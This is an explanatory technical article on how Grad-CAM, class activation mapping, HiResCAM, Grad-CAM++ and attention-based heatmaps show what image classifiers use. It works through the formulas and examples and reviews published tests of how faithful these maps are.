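# Grad-CAM, attention rollout and Shapley attribution: how they picture what an image classifier used, where they fail, and how they are tested

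## What a contribution heatmap claims to show

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and gives a number to each class on a fixed list ("dog", "horse", "ladybug"). A contribution heatmap, or saliency map, is an array with one number per pixel or region of the photograph. People usually view it as a layer of colour over the image and read it as showing which parts contributed to the number for one class. Engineers use heatmaps to find out why a classifier made a mistake, or whether it reached a right answer for a bad reason. Grad-CAM, attention rollout and Shapley attribution are three well-known ways of computing a heatmap. They define contribution differently, and researchers have not agreed on which definition a heatmap should use. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still no consensus on what these maps are for.

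### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or about 150,000 numbers in all. It multiplies, adds and trims these numbers in a series of steps called layers. The last layer produces a class score (or logit) for each class, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. During training, an algorithm adjusts the multipliers, called weights, over many labelled photographs until the right class tends to get the highest score.

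A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results. In one dimension, the filter (−1, +1) slid along a row of brightness values 0, 0, 9, 9 gives 0, 9, 0, so it responds only where the row turns from dark to bright. The grid of one filter's responses across the whole image is a feature map. Each later layer slides its own filters over the previous layer's feature maps, and most networks shrink the grid along the way. Late layers therefore have few positions, each covering a wide part of the photograph, and their filters tend to respond to object parts such as ears or wheels. In VGG, an older network common in this literature, the last convolutional layer's feature maps have only 14 by 14 positions. The layers after it combine those maps into class scores.

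*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which needs no such filters. The model cuts the image into square patches. If the image is 224 pixels wide and high and each patch is 16, there are 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds information about the patch's position, and puts an extra element called the class token in front. The class token doesn't correspond to any part of the image. The patches and the class token are together called the model's tokens.

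In every layer the tokens exchange information through attention. For each token, the layer computes a row of attention weights, one for every token including itself. The weights are never negative and add up to one, and the token receives a mixture of all the tokens' content in those proportions. If the class token gives a weight of 0.30 to a patch on a dog's head and 0.001 to a patch of sky, 30% of the mixture comes from the first patch. A layer does this several times in parallel, in separate attention heads, and adds the result to what each token already held. The smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 full sets of attention weights for a single photograph. The class scores come from the class token after the last layer, so anything a patch contributes has to reach that token by then.

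In both kinds of classifier, the gradient of a class score with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and everything else at that layer stays the same. If raising one response in a feature map by 0.01 raises the dog score by 0.03, the gradient there is 3. Gradients take little compute because a single backward pass through the network gives them for a whole layer. But they describe only tiny changes, and the rate may be quite different by the time the response has dropped to zero.

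### Three meanings of "this region contributed"

Suppose a photograph shows the same dog twice, once directly on the left and once in a mirror on the right, and the classifier finds both views equally convincing. Let *a* stand for the evidence from the left view and *b* for the evidence from the right, each equal to 1 when the view is visible and 0 when it is not. Let the dog score be

score = 10 × min(*a* + *b*, 1)

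The classifier adds up the evidence from the two views, up to a ceiling of 1. With both views visible, the sum is 2, which the ceiling reduces to 1, and the score is 10. Blanking out either view alone lowers the sum to 1, so the score is still 10. Blanking out both lowers the score to 0.

Did the left view contribute? That depends on which of these columns the question is about.

| Region | Weight in the sum | Fall in score when removed | Share of the score, split equally |
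|---|---|---|---|
| Left view | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Right view | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Both together | 1 each | 10 | 10 |

On the first meaning, a region contributed if it entered the calculation of the score with non-zero weight, and both views did. On the second, a region contributed if removing it changes the score, so neither view contributed, although together they account for the whole score. On the third, a region's contribution is the share of the score it should be credited with, and 5 for each view seems the only fair split.

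The second and third columns measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes attribution, which divides a single prediction into portions, from a causal effect, which is what would change under an intervention. In the dog photograph, every possible experiment with the two views yields one of four scores (10, 10, 10 and 0), none of which is 5. The equal split comes from a rule, adopted by whoever computes the heatmap, that interchangeable regions get equal credit. The rule is sensible, but it isn't part of what the classifier does.

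The gradient is zero for both views because the sum is already well above the ceiling, so a slight change in *a* or *b* has no effect. This is a known weakness of gradients. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) proposed comparing each input with a reference value, partly so that the method could still assign importance where the gradient is zero.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) measured how often real photographs behave like this one. They divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs into 49 squares and searched for the smallest sets of squares that kept VGG's confidence at 90% or more of its original level. They found two or more such sets with no square in common in 11% to 18% of the photographs, depending on how thorough the search was. When the sets could share one square, the figure was 31%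 in the most thorough search. A single goldfinch could have several separate regions, each enough for VGG to classify it confidently as a goldfinch. These percentages are probably underestimates, since a limited search can miss sets.

The type of classifier matters too. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, started from such sufficient sets, deleted squares one at a time, and counted the smaller sets that kept at least half of the original confidence. They found about 300 per photograph for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and more than 7,000 for Swin-T, a transformer. The older convolutional networks tended to need only one of several parts of the image, while most of the transformers combined many parts and lost confidence gradually as squares were deleted. Jiang and colleagues attributed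 much of the difference to how a network rescales its numbers between layers, and less to whether it uses filters or attention.

The effect of removing pixels also depends on what else is visible. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, call a set of pixels sufficient if the classifier still gives the same class with everything else masked, and necessary if masking that set alone changes the class. Each view of the dog is sufficient but not necessary. Kelly and Chockler show that a sufficient set can stop being sufficient as more of the photograph is restored. In one example, a small set of pixels was enough for ResNet-50 to output "ladybug". Adding a handful of pixels from the same photograph changed the output to "eft", a young newt, and restoring the whole photograph changed it back to "ladybug".

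This is a problem for any heatmap, which gives each region only one number. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that taking a heatmap at face value assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other, which they plainly don't in the dog photograph.

### Removing a region means putting something in its place

So far "removing" a view has sounded simple. A person can ignore part of a picture, but a convolutional network needs a number at every pixel, so whoever removes a region has to choose what goes there instead. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, catalogue the options that researchers have used. For images the main ones are:

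- black, which means zero in every colour channel
- a default such as mid-grey or the average colour
- the neighbouring pixels, stretched over the gap
- a blurred copy of the region, which leaves large smooth things such as mountains in place
- new content from a generative model, made to fit the surroundings
- values drawn from other images, with the classifier's output averaged over many draws

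In a vision transformer, one can instead drop the patch's token or mask attention so that every attention weight on that patch is zero.

None of these is neutral. A photograph with black squares in it has hard edges and flat dark areas that few training photographs contain, so training gives no assurance about how a classifier will treat it. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out scattered patches in a photograph of a flatworm, and ResNet-50 classified the result as "crossword puzzle", a label that fits the pattern of squares but not the worm. Across many images, its predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", and with a quarter of the image removed they were largely unrelated to the original subject. The fall in the "flatworm" score after such a removal therefore reflects both the loss of the worm and the addition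 of the squares.

The choice of fill can also change the heatmap. Jain and colleagues computed heatmaps for ResNet-50 using LIME, a method that switches regions off in many combinations, with eight different fill colours. The top-ranked regions agreed across colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would have. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) faces the same problem in comparing six removal methods on a model that answers questions about images. It notes that black pixels still carry information, and it leaves out generative filling because the result depends on the model that does the filling.

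Dropping patches from a vision transformer works much better. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, a small vision transformer kept its original answer even with large parts of the image gone, and when the answer did change, it was usually to something related, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that discarding patches avoids the bias altogether. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, are more cautious, which seems right. The model may never have been trained on partial sets of patches, so they recommend training or fine-tuning it with randomly masked patches first. Even then, the remaining tokens take over the dropped tokens' share of attention, because each row of attention weights must add up to one.

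### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can look right but misrepresent how the classifier reached its output, and an accurate heatmap can look wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and "plausibility" for how convincing the explanation is to people.

In the best-known illustration, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older type of model based on image statistics, both trained on the same public collection of photographs. Both recognised horses well. The deep network's heatmap lay on the horse and rider, while the older model's lay mostly on the lower left corner of the picture, which held a small source tag with copyright information. About a fifth of the horse photographs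 carried such a tag, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the competition that used these photographs had overlooked it for many years.

A heatmap that highlights a copyright mark looks implausible, and a viewer might well assume the heatmap is wrong. Lapuschkin and colleagues checked by editing the photographs. Cutting out the mark considerably weakened the older model's "horse" decision but barely affected the deep network's. Pasting a mark onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". The odd-looking heatmap was therefore faithful to the older model, and one outlining the horse would have been misleading. For the deep network, an outline of the horse and rider was roughly accurate. Since both models were given the same photograph, a viewer couldn't tell which heatmap was faithful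 from the picture alone.

This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness: people who rate heatmaps by eye are measuring plausibility. Nobody can observe a network's "reasoning" directly to compare it with the map, so researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. The three meanings add a further difficulty for heatmaps. A map with zero on both dogs is faithful to what happens when either view disappears, but badly misleading about where the score came from.

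The three methods use different information. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM for convolutional networks in *Grad-CAM*. It uses the gradients of a class score at a late layer to weight that layer's feature maps. Attention rollout uses only a transformer's attention weights, taken layer by layer, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Shapley attribution runs the classifier on many versions of the image with parts removed and converts the differences in output into shares. For the two dogs, the gradients are 0 and 0 while the shares are 5 and 5, and both calculations are correct.

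## How Grad-CAM is computed

Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping, an earlier method that works only for convolutional networks whose last layers have a particular form. For those networks, the heatmap divides the class score exactly among locations. Grad-CAM works for many more networks, but its heatmaps usually don't divide the score exactly.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that end in two simple steps. Global average pooling replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer with a single number, its average. One linear layer then multiplies each average by a weight for the class and adds up the results. Let *A*ₖ(*p*) be the response of feature map *k* at location *p*, *Z* the number of locations, and *w*ₖ the weight that connects map *k* to the class. The class score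 is

*S* = Σₖ *w*ₖ × [(1/*Z*) Σₚ *A*ₖ(*p*)]

The order of addition doesn't affect the total, so the sum over locations can move to the outside:

*S* = Σₚ [(1/*Z*) Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*p*)]

The bracket now holds one number per location, and these numbers add up to the class score. They form the class activation map. (Zhou and colleagues leave out 1/*Z* because they define pooling as a plain sum. They also set the linear layer's bias, a constant added to the score, to zero. With a bias, the map would add up to the score minus that constant.)

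Suppose a network has two feature maps with four locations each. For the class "dog", the map that responds to ears has a weight of 2, and the map that responds to wheels has a weight of −1.

| Location | Ear map | Wheel map | 2 × ear − 1 × wheel | Divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 6 | −6 | −1.5 |
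| Total | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The two maps average 1.5 and 2, so the dog score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 2 = 1. The last column also adds up to 1, because the ears at the top contributed 3 and the wheels at the bottom took away 2.

Each class has its own weights, so the same photograph produces a different map for each class. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part of a building, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

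The decomposition is exact for locations in the last feature maps, but not for pixels, since each response in a late layer depends on a wide area of the photograph. It also requires a network with only pooling and a linear layer between those maps and the class scores. VGG has several other layers there, so Zhou and colleagues removed them, added a new convolutional layer, pooling and a linear layer, and trained the network further. Its classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%, and the resulting heatmaps explain the modified network rather than the original VGG.

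### The Grad-CAM steps

Selvaraju and colleagues avoided the retraining by computing the weights from gradients. Their method has six steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network, and choose a class and a convolutional layer, normally the last.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every response in that layer's feature maps.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map, which gives one weight per map: αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σₚ ∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ(*p*).
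4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the maps together.
5. Set negative values to zero. The heatmap at location *p* is then *L*(*p*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ₖ(*p*)).
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph, filling in smoothly between the grid points, and rescale it for display.

Computing Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it needs far less computation than methods that run the classifier on many altered photographs. But each step after the first discards some information.

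The weight is computed from gradients, so it treats the class score as if it changed at a constant rate, however much the feature map changes. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a "partial linearization" of the later layers. The original method uses the gradient of the class score, but *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) reports that some implementations use the probability instead. A class's probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall, so those heatmaps mix evidence for the class with evidence against the others.

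Averaging the gradients discards where in a feature map the score is sensitive. If a stronger wheel response near the bottom of a photograph raises the "car" score and a stronger one near the top lowers it by the same amount, the average gradient is zero and the wheel map contributes nothing to the heatmap. HiResCAM, a later variant, keeps this information by multiplying gradients and responses location by location. Adding the maps together also hides which patterns were involved, so a location with strong evidence both for and against the class can look the same as one with no evidence.

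Setting negative values to zero removes the evidence against the class. In the small example, the heatmap keeps the 2 and the 1 but loses the −0.5 and the −1.5, so it adds up to 3 although the class score is 1. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this step by arguing that negative locations probably belong to other objects. When they left it out, the share of photographs in which the method failed to locate the object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good reason to keep the step for finding objects, but it doesn't show that the negative values misrepresented the network. In the same tests, replacing every gradient with its absolute value lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%, even though this ignores whether a feature counts for or against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so failing to tell classes apart hardly raises the error.

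The last step, enlarging the heatmap to the size of the image, makes it look more detailed than it is. VGG's final 14 × 14 grid has only 196 values, but the enlarged heatmap has 50,176 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that the coarse grid was why their heatmaps missed thin objects such as bicycles. They devised a sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged heatmap by a fine-grained gradient image.

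Rescaling also removes the heatmap's overall strength. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the two animals almost none. The heatmaps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the right animals. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, which is fair for locating the animals. But it also means that a bright, well-placed heatmap for a class is no evidence that the network gave that class a high probability.

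### Why Grad-CAM matches class activation mapping

When the network does end in average pooling and one linear layer, the two methods agree, and the proof is short. The class score is

*S* = Σₖ *w*ₖ × (1/*Z*) Σₚ *A*ₖ(*p*)

Raising a single response *A*ₖ(*p*) by a small amount raises the average of map *k* by 1/*Z* of that amount, and the score by *w*ₖ/*Z* of it. The gradient is therefore *w*ₖ/*Z* at every location in the map. The average of *Z* identical numbers is the same number, so αₖ = *w*ₖ/*Z*, and

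Σₖ αₖ *A*ₖ(*p*) = (1/*Z*) Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*p*)

The right-hand side equals the contribution of location *p* to the class score. In the example, the gradients are 2/4 = 0.5 throughout the ear map and −1/4 = −0.25 throughout the wheel map, and the weighted sum again gives 2, 1, −0.5 and −1.5. The constant 1/*Z* has no effect once the map is rescaled, and it disappears if pooling is a plain sum. Grad-CAM then differs from class activation mapping only in removing negative values.

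The proof works because the gradient is the same everywhere in a feature map, so averaging it loses no information. ResNet-50 has this kind of ending, so Grad-CAM at its last convolutional layer gives the positive part of an exact decomposition of the class score, with no retraining. VGG-16 instead follows its convolutional layers with a layer that has a separate weight for every location of every feature map, so the gradient varies across a map and the average only summarizes it. The formula still produces a heatmap, but the values before clipping aren't guaranteed to add up to the class score.

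### What the original tests found

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested how well Grad-CAM locates objects, using VGG-16. They kept the parts of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected part, and compared it with one that people had drawn around the object. A photograph counted as correct only if both the class and the box were right. The top-1 figures use only the network's first choice of class, while the top-5 figures allow any of its five best guesses.

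| Error on ImageNet validation photographs | Grad-CAM, original VGG-16 | Class activation mapping, modified VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 localisation | 56.51% | 57.20% |
| Top-5 localisation | 46.41% | 45.14% |
| Top-1 classification | 30.38% | 33.40% |

Grad-CAM's lead of 0.69 percentage points over class activation mapping in top-1 localisation seems to come from the better classifier. The original VGG-16 classified 69.62% of the photographs correctly. Grad-CAM also had the right box in 43.49% of all the photographs, or about 62 of every 100 correctly classified. For class activation mapping, the figure is about 64. Grad-CAM was therefore no better at placing the box, but it did nearly as well without modifying the network.

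A second test came closer to measuring faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how the class score changed, and compared the ranking of patches by score change with their ranking in the heatmap. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. Grad-CAM reached 0.254, class activation mapping 0.208, and Guided Backpropagation, a method that traces modified gradients back to the pixels, 0.168. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods. The order of the correlations supports them, at least if covering patches is an acceptable removal method, but 0.254 is weak, so a patch's brightness in the heatmap was a poor predictor of how much covering it would change the score.

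In a test from the Grad-CAM paper, 43 online workers looked at heatmap images and chose which of two objects in a photograph each one depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM. With Guided Backpropagation they were right 44.44% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Perhaps the most persuasive result came from a VGG-16 network that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. It reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced set of photographs, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hair. The cause turned out to be the training pictures, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%. The heatmaps had suggested that the network relied on gender but didn't prove it, and the improvement after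 retraining supported that explanation.

### Applying it to vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so Grad-CAM requires a substitute. The usual approach is to take the tokens at some point in the network, set aside the class token, and arrange the patch tokens by their patches' positions in the image. In ViT-B/16, a standard model with 16-pixel patches, each token is a list of 768 numbers. The first number from each of the 196 patch tokens fills one 14 × 14 grid, the second fills another, and so on. These 768 grids replace the feature maps in the formula.

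Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that this rearrangement is only for display. After several layers of attention, a patch's token also contains information from elsewhere in the image, so a bright square doesn't necessarily mean the evidence came from that square.

Where in the network the tokens come from also matters. Grad-CAM can't use the last layer's output in a model that reads the class from the class token. In each transformer layer, or block, attention comes first, and the block then processes each token separately. After the last block's attention step, a patch can therefore no longer affect the class token, which *Attention Guided CAM* (2024) notes is the only token connected to the classification output. The gradient of every final patch token is exactly zero, and the heatmap is blank.

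The remedy is to take the tokens from an earlier point, where a change in a patch token can still affect the class token. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) uses the normalised tokens at the start of the last block, just before attention, which is also the standard setting in a popular software library. A patch's gradient depends partly on how strongly the class token attends to it, but Grad-CAM averages the gradients and applies the same weights to every patch. A patch that receives little or no attention from the class token in the last block can therefore still appear bright in the heatmap.

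Some vision transformers average their final patch tokens instead of using a class token. The final patch tokens in those models do receive gradients, and the proof above applies unchanged if a single linear layer follows the average.

Even with a class token, Grad-CAM has many workable settings. Wall and colleagues list six places within a block from which to take the numbers, and two ways of weighting them, by the average gradient of the patch tokens or by the gradient of the class token. Across the 12 blocks of ViT-B/16, that makes well over 100 possible heatmaps for one photograph and one class. When they computed these for a photograph of a terrier, some highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like the reverse of the others. Some choices matter less. *LeGrad* (2024) reports only a slight difference between including and excluding the class token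 when computing the gradients.

Few researchers explain which version they used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that did. Without knowing which version was used, a reader can't reproduce the heatmap or rule out that the researchers picked the most convincing of many heatmaps.

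### Grad-CAM++

The best-known variant is Grad-CAM++, which Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed for photographs with several objects of the same class. They argued that averaging the gradients favours patterns that cover a large area. Suppose three feature maps respond to three views of an object, at 15, 4 and 2 of 80 locations, and the gradient is 1 at those locations and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest view almost disappears from the heatmap.

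Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. If *g*ₖ(*p*) is the gradient at location *p* of map *k*, the new weight for the map is

Σₚ βₖ(*p*) × max(0, *g*ₖ(*p*)), where βₖ(*p*) = 1 / (2 + *g*ₖ(*p*) × Σ *A*ₖ)

and Σ *A*ₖ is the sum of all responses in the map. The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the result by dimming each photograph wherever the heatmap was weak. VGG-16's confidence fell by 36.84% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 46.56% with Grad-CAM, which suggests that Grad-CAM++ kept more of what the network needed.

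Lerma and Lucas doubt that the elaborate coefficient β in Grad-CAM++ makes much difference. They found that the second term in its denominator is usually tiny, so β stays close to 1/2. For one photograph in VGG-16, it ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53, excluding outliers, and the pattern held across 10,000 photographs. Grad-CAM++ is then practically the same as Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero before averaging. They also found errors in the derivation of the formula, which treats β as a constant although it depends on the responses. With a constant β, the weights in the example keep the ratio 15 to 4 to 2, which undermines the original motive for Grad-CAM++.

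In networks that end in average pooling, dropping negative gradients before summing the feature maps removes every map that counts against the class. The heatmap then no longer matches the exact decomposition, even where the decomposition is positive.

### Present use

Grad-CAM is still widely used ten years after its introduction. Wall and colleagues found their 175 papers by searching only a few major conferences and one journal for work on vision transformers. Of these papers, 135 used Grad-CAM only as an illustration. Heatmaps are also common in medical research. Fotopoulos (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies, of which 305 explained their models after training, most often with visual methods such as Grad-CAM. Of the 193 studies that reported some validation, 104 relied on expert or user judgement, and only 10 relied on quantitative measures alone.

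## Why Grad-CAM can mark regions the classifier did not use

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight and applies it at every location. This causes no error if the rest of the network treats all locations alike. Otherwise, the heatmap can be bright at a location that lowered the class score or had no effect on it.

### A four-cell example

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has one feature map with four cells. The network multiplies each cell's response by that cell's own weight and adds the results to get the class score.

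| Cell | Response | Weight | Response × weight | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | −2 | −4 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 8 − 4 = 4. The gradient at each cell equals the cell's weight, and the average of the four gradients is (4 + 0 − 2 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies every response by 0.5, so both left cells get a value of 1, although the top one added 8 to the score and the bottom one subtracted 4.

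If the −2 becomes 0, the bottom left cell no longer affects the score, which is 8 whatever that cell's response. The average gradient rises to 1, and Grad-CAM gives both left cells the value 2, so the unused cell appears as bright as the top left cell, which supplied the whole score.

Averaging can also hide a cell that contributes. If the bottom left weight is −6, the average gradient is −0.5 and both left cells get −1. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the heatmap is blank even though the top left cell adds 8 to the class score.

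### HiResCAM and its guarantee

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced this problem to the averaging step. Once the gradients have been averaged, all that a feature map can add to the heatmap is a scaled copy of itself, with every sign reversed if the weight is negative. It can't count for the class in one place and against it in another. Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each response by the gradient at the same location:

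*H*(*p*) = Σₖ [∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ(*p*)] × *A*ₖ(*p*)

In the example this gives 8, 0, −4 and 0, which is the "response × weight" column.

HiResCAM comes with a guarantee for one kind of network. Suppose a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, with a separate weight *w*ₖ(*p*) for each location of each map and a constant *b*:

*S* = Σₖ Σₚ *w*ₖ(*p*) *A*ₖ(*p*) + *b*

The gradient at each location is then *w*ₖ(*p*), so *H*(*p*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*p*) *A*ₖ(*p*). The network adds up these same terms, and their sum over all locations is *S* − *b*.

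The products need not add up to the score if several layers follow the feature maps, as in VGG-16, or if the user picks an earlier convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin state that neither method has a guarantee in these cases. The guarantee also covers only the first of the three meanings of contribution, entering the calculation with non-zero weight. It doesn't imply that blacking out the pixels under the top left cell would lower the score by 8, because those pixels may affect other cells too.

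When average pooling comes before the linear layer, all the weights within a feature map are equal, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap. This is the case at the last convolutional layer of ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin therefore built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling and trained them to recognise 20 kinds of object. They then measured the distance between each heatmap and the true contributions of the locations. For HiResCAM the distance was zero by definition, because HiResCAM computes the true contributions, so the measurement isn't an independent test of that method. For Grad-CAM the average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the network and the class, which shows that averaging does distort heatmaps in trained networks.

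Averaging can make a heatmap look more plausible while making it less faithful to the classifier. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps from ResNet-34. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM heatmaps to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 53% of the answers named Grad-CAM as the more focused and 26% named HiResCAM. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, at 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM.

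The consequences could be serious in medicine. Draelos and Carin show two chest scans in which a network had predicted a lung abnormality. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, which would lead a doctor to distrust the network for the wrong reason. They chose these scans as illustrations, so the scans don't show how often this happens. By contrast, *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which classifies malicious programs converted into images, compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM heatmaps for two samples and found the differences negligible.

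### Heat in a part of the image that cannot matter

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, took a more direct approach by disconnecting part of the image from the output, so that any heat the map showed there had to be wrong.

They began with a theorem about a small, untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with *V* filters, a step that sets negative responses to zero, a pooling step that keeps the largest response in each small block, and one linear layer. They set to zero all the linear weights for the lower half of the feature maps. The filters and the remaining weights are random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, with variance τ². If *V* is greater than 20, the average Grad-CAM value at location *p*, taken over all random draws, is at least

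[(*V* − 20)/√*V*] × √(*h*′*w*′/16π) × [τ²/(*hw*)] × ‖*m*‖

Here *h* × *w* and *h*′ × *w*′ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling, and ‖*m*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch under *p*. The bound is above zero wherever the patch isn't completely black, and it does not depend on whether *p* lies in the connected or disconnected half.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound because only clipping makes the average positive. The random weights are centred on zero, so before clipping the value at a location is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM then sets the negative values to zero, which leaves a positive average. A given location in the disconnected half therefore lights up in about half of untrained networks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the theorem's main limitation is that it covers only untrained networks, although they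 cite work showing that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues took VGG-16, removed its last pooling step, and cut the connections from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of the final feature maps to the layers that follow, keeping them at zero throughout training on ImageNet. Each filter covers neighbouring positions, so pixels somewhat below the cut can still affect the rows above it. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. They call this area the dead zone. The network still put the right class first for 66.5% of the validation photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut.

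The researchers made two sets of 100 test images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. In STACK-MIX, the top 170 pixel rows come from one photograph and the bottom 54 from another of the same class. In STACK-GEN, an image generator drew one animal on top of another of the same kind, and the researchers cropped the picture so that one animal lay mostly in the dead zone. For each heatmap, they took the square root of the sum of the squared values in the dead zone and divided it by the same quantity for the whole heatmap.

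| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the square root of the dead zone's share of the heatmap's summed squared values, which differs from its share of the heat. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score √0.24, or about 49%, although only 24% of its heat is in the dead zone. A score of 22.7% means that about 5% of the squared total is there. Grad-CAM therefore put much less heat in the dead zone than an even spread would have, though the result varied widely between images (±13.4 percentage points on STACK-MIX). EigenCAM, which shows the dominant pattern in the feature maps and ignores the class, did no better than an even spread.

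The correct value is still zero, and nobody had trained this network to fool a heatmap. Blurring from enlargement can't be the cause either, because the connected rows of the feature maps lie well above the dead zone. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mention that Grad-CAM passes a well-known check that randomises a network's weights. That check therefore doesn't detect this error.

HiResCAM scores zero because the gradient is exactly zero wherever the connections are cut. But its heatmap is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, and only 24% of the image has no influence on the class score. Pixels in the 37% between can affect the score through the feature-map rows above the cut, yet HiResCAM never marks them. It correctly shows which feature-map cells the later layers use, but a cell can also depend on pixels outside the area beneath it.

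### Does this happen in ResNet?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave ResNet to future work. ResNet averages each feature map before its final linear layer, which makes the gradient uniform across the map, so the error in the four-cell example can't occur at the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet. They point out that ending a network in a single linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet, but this doesn't show that their theorem covers most modern networks.

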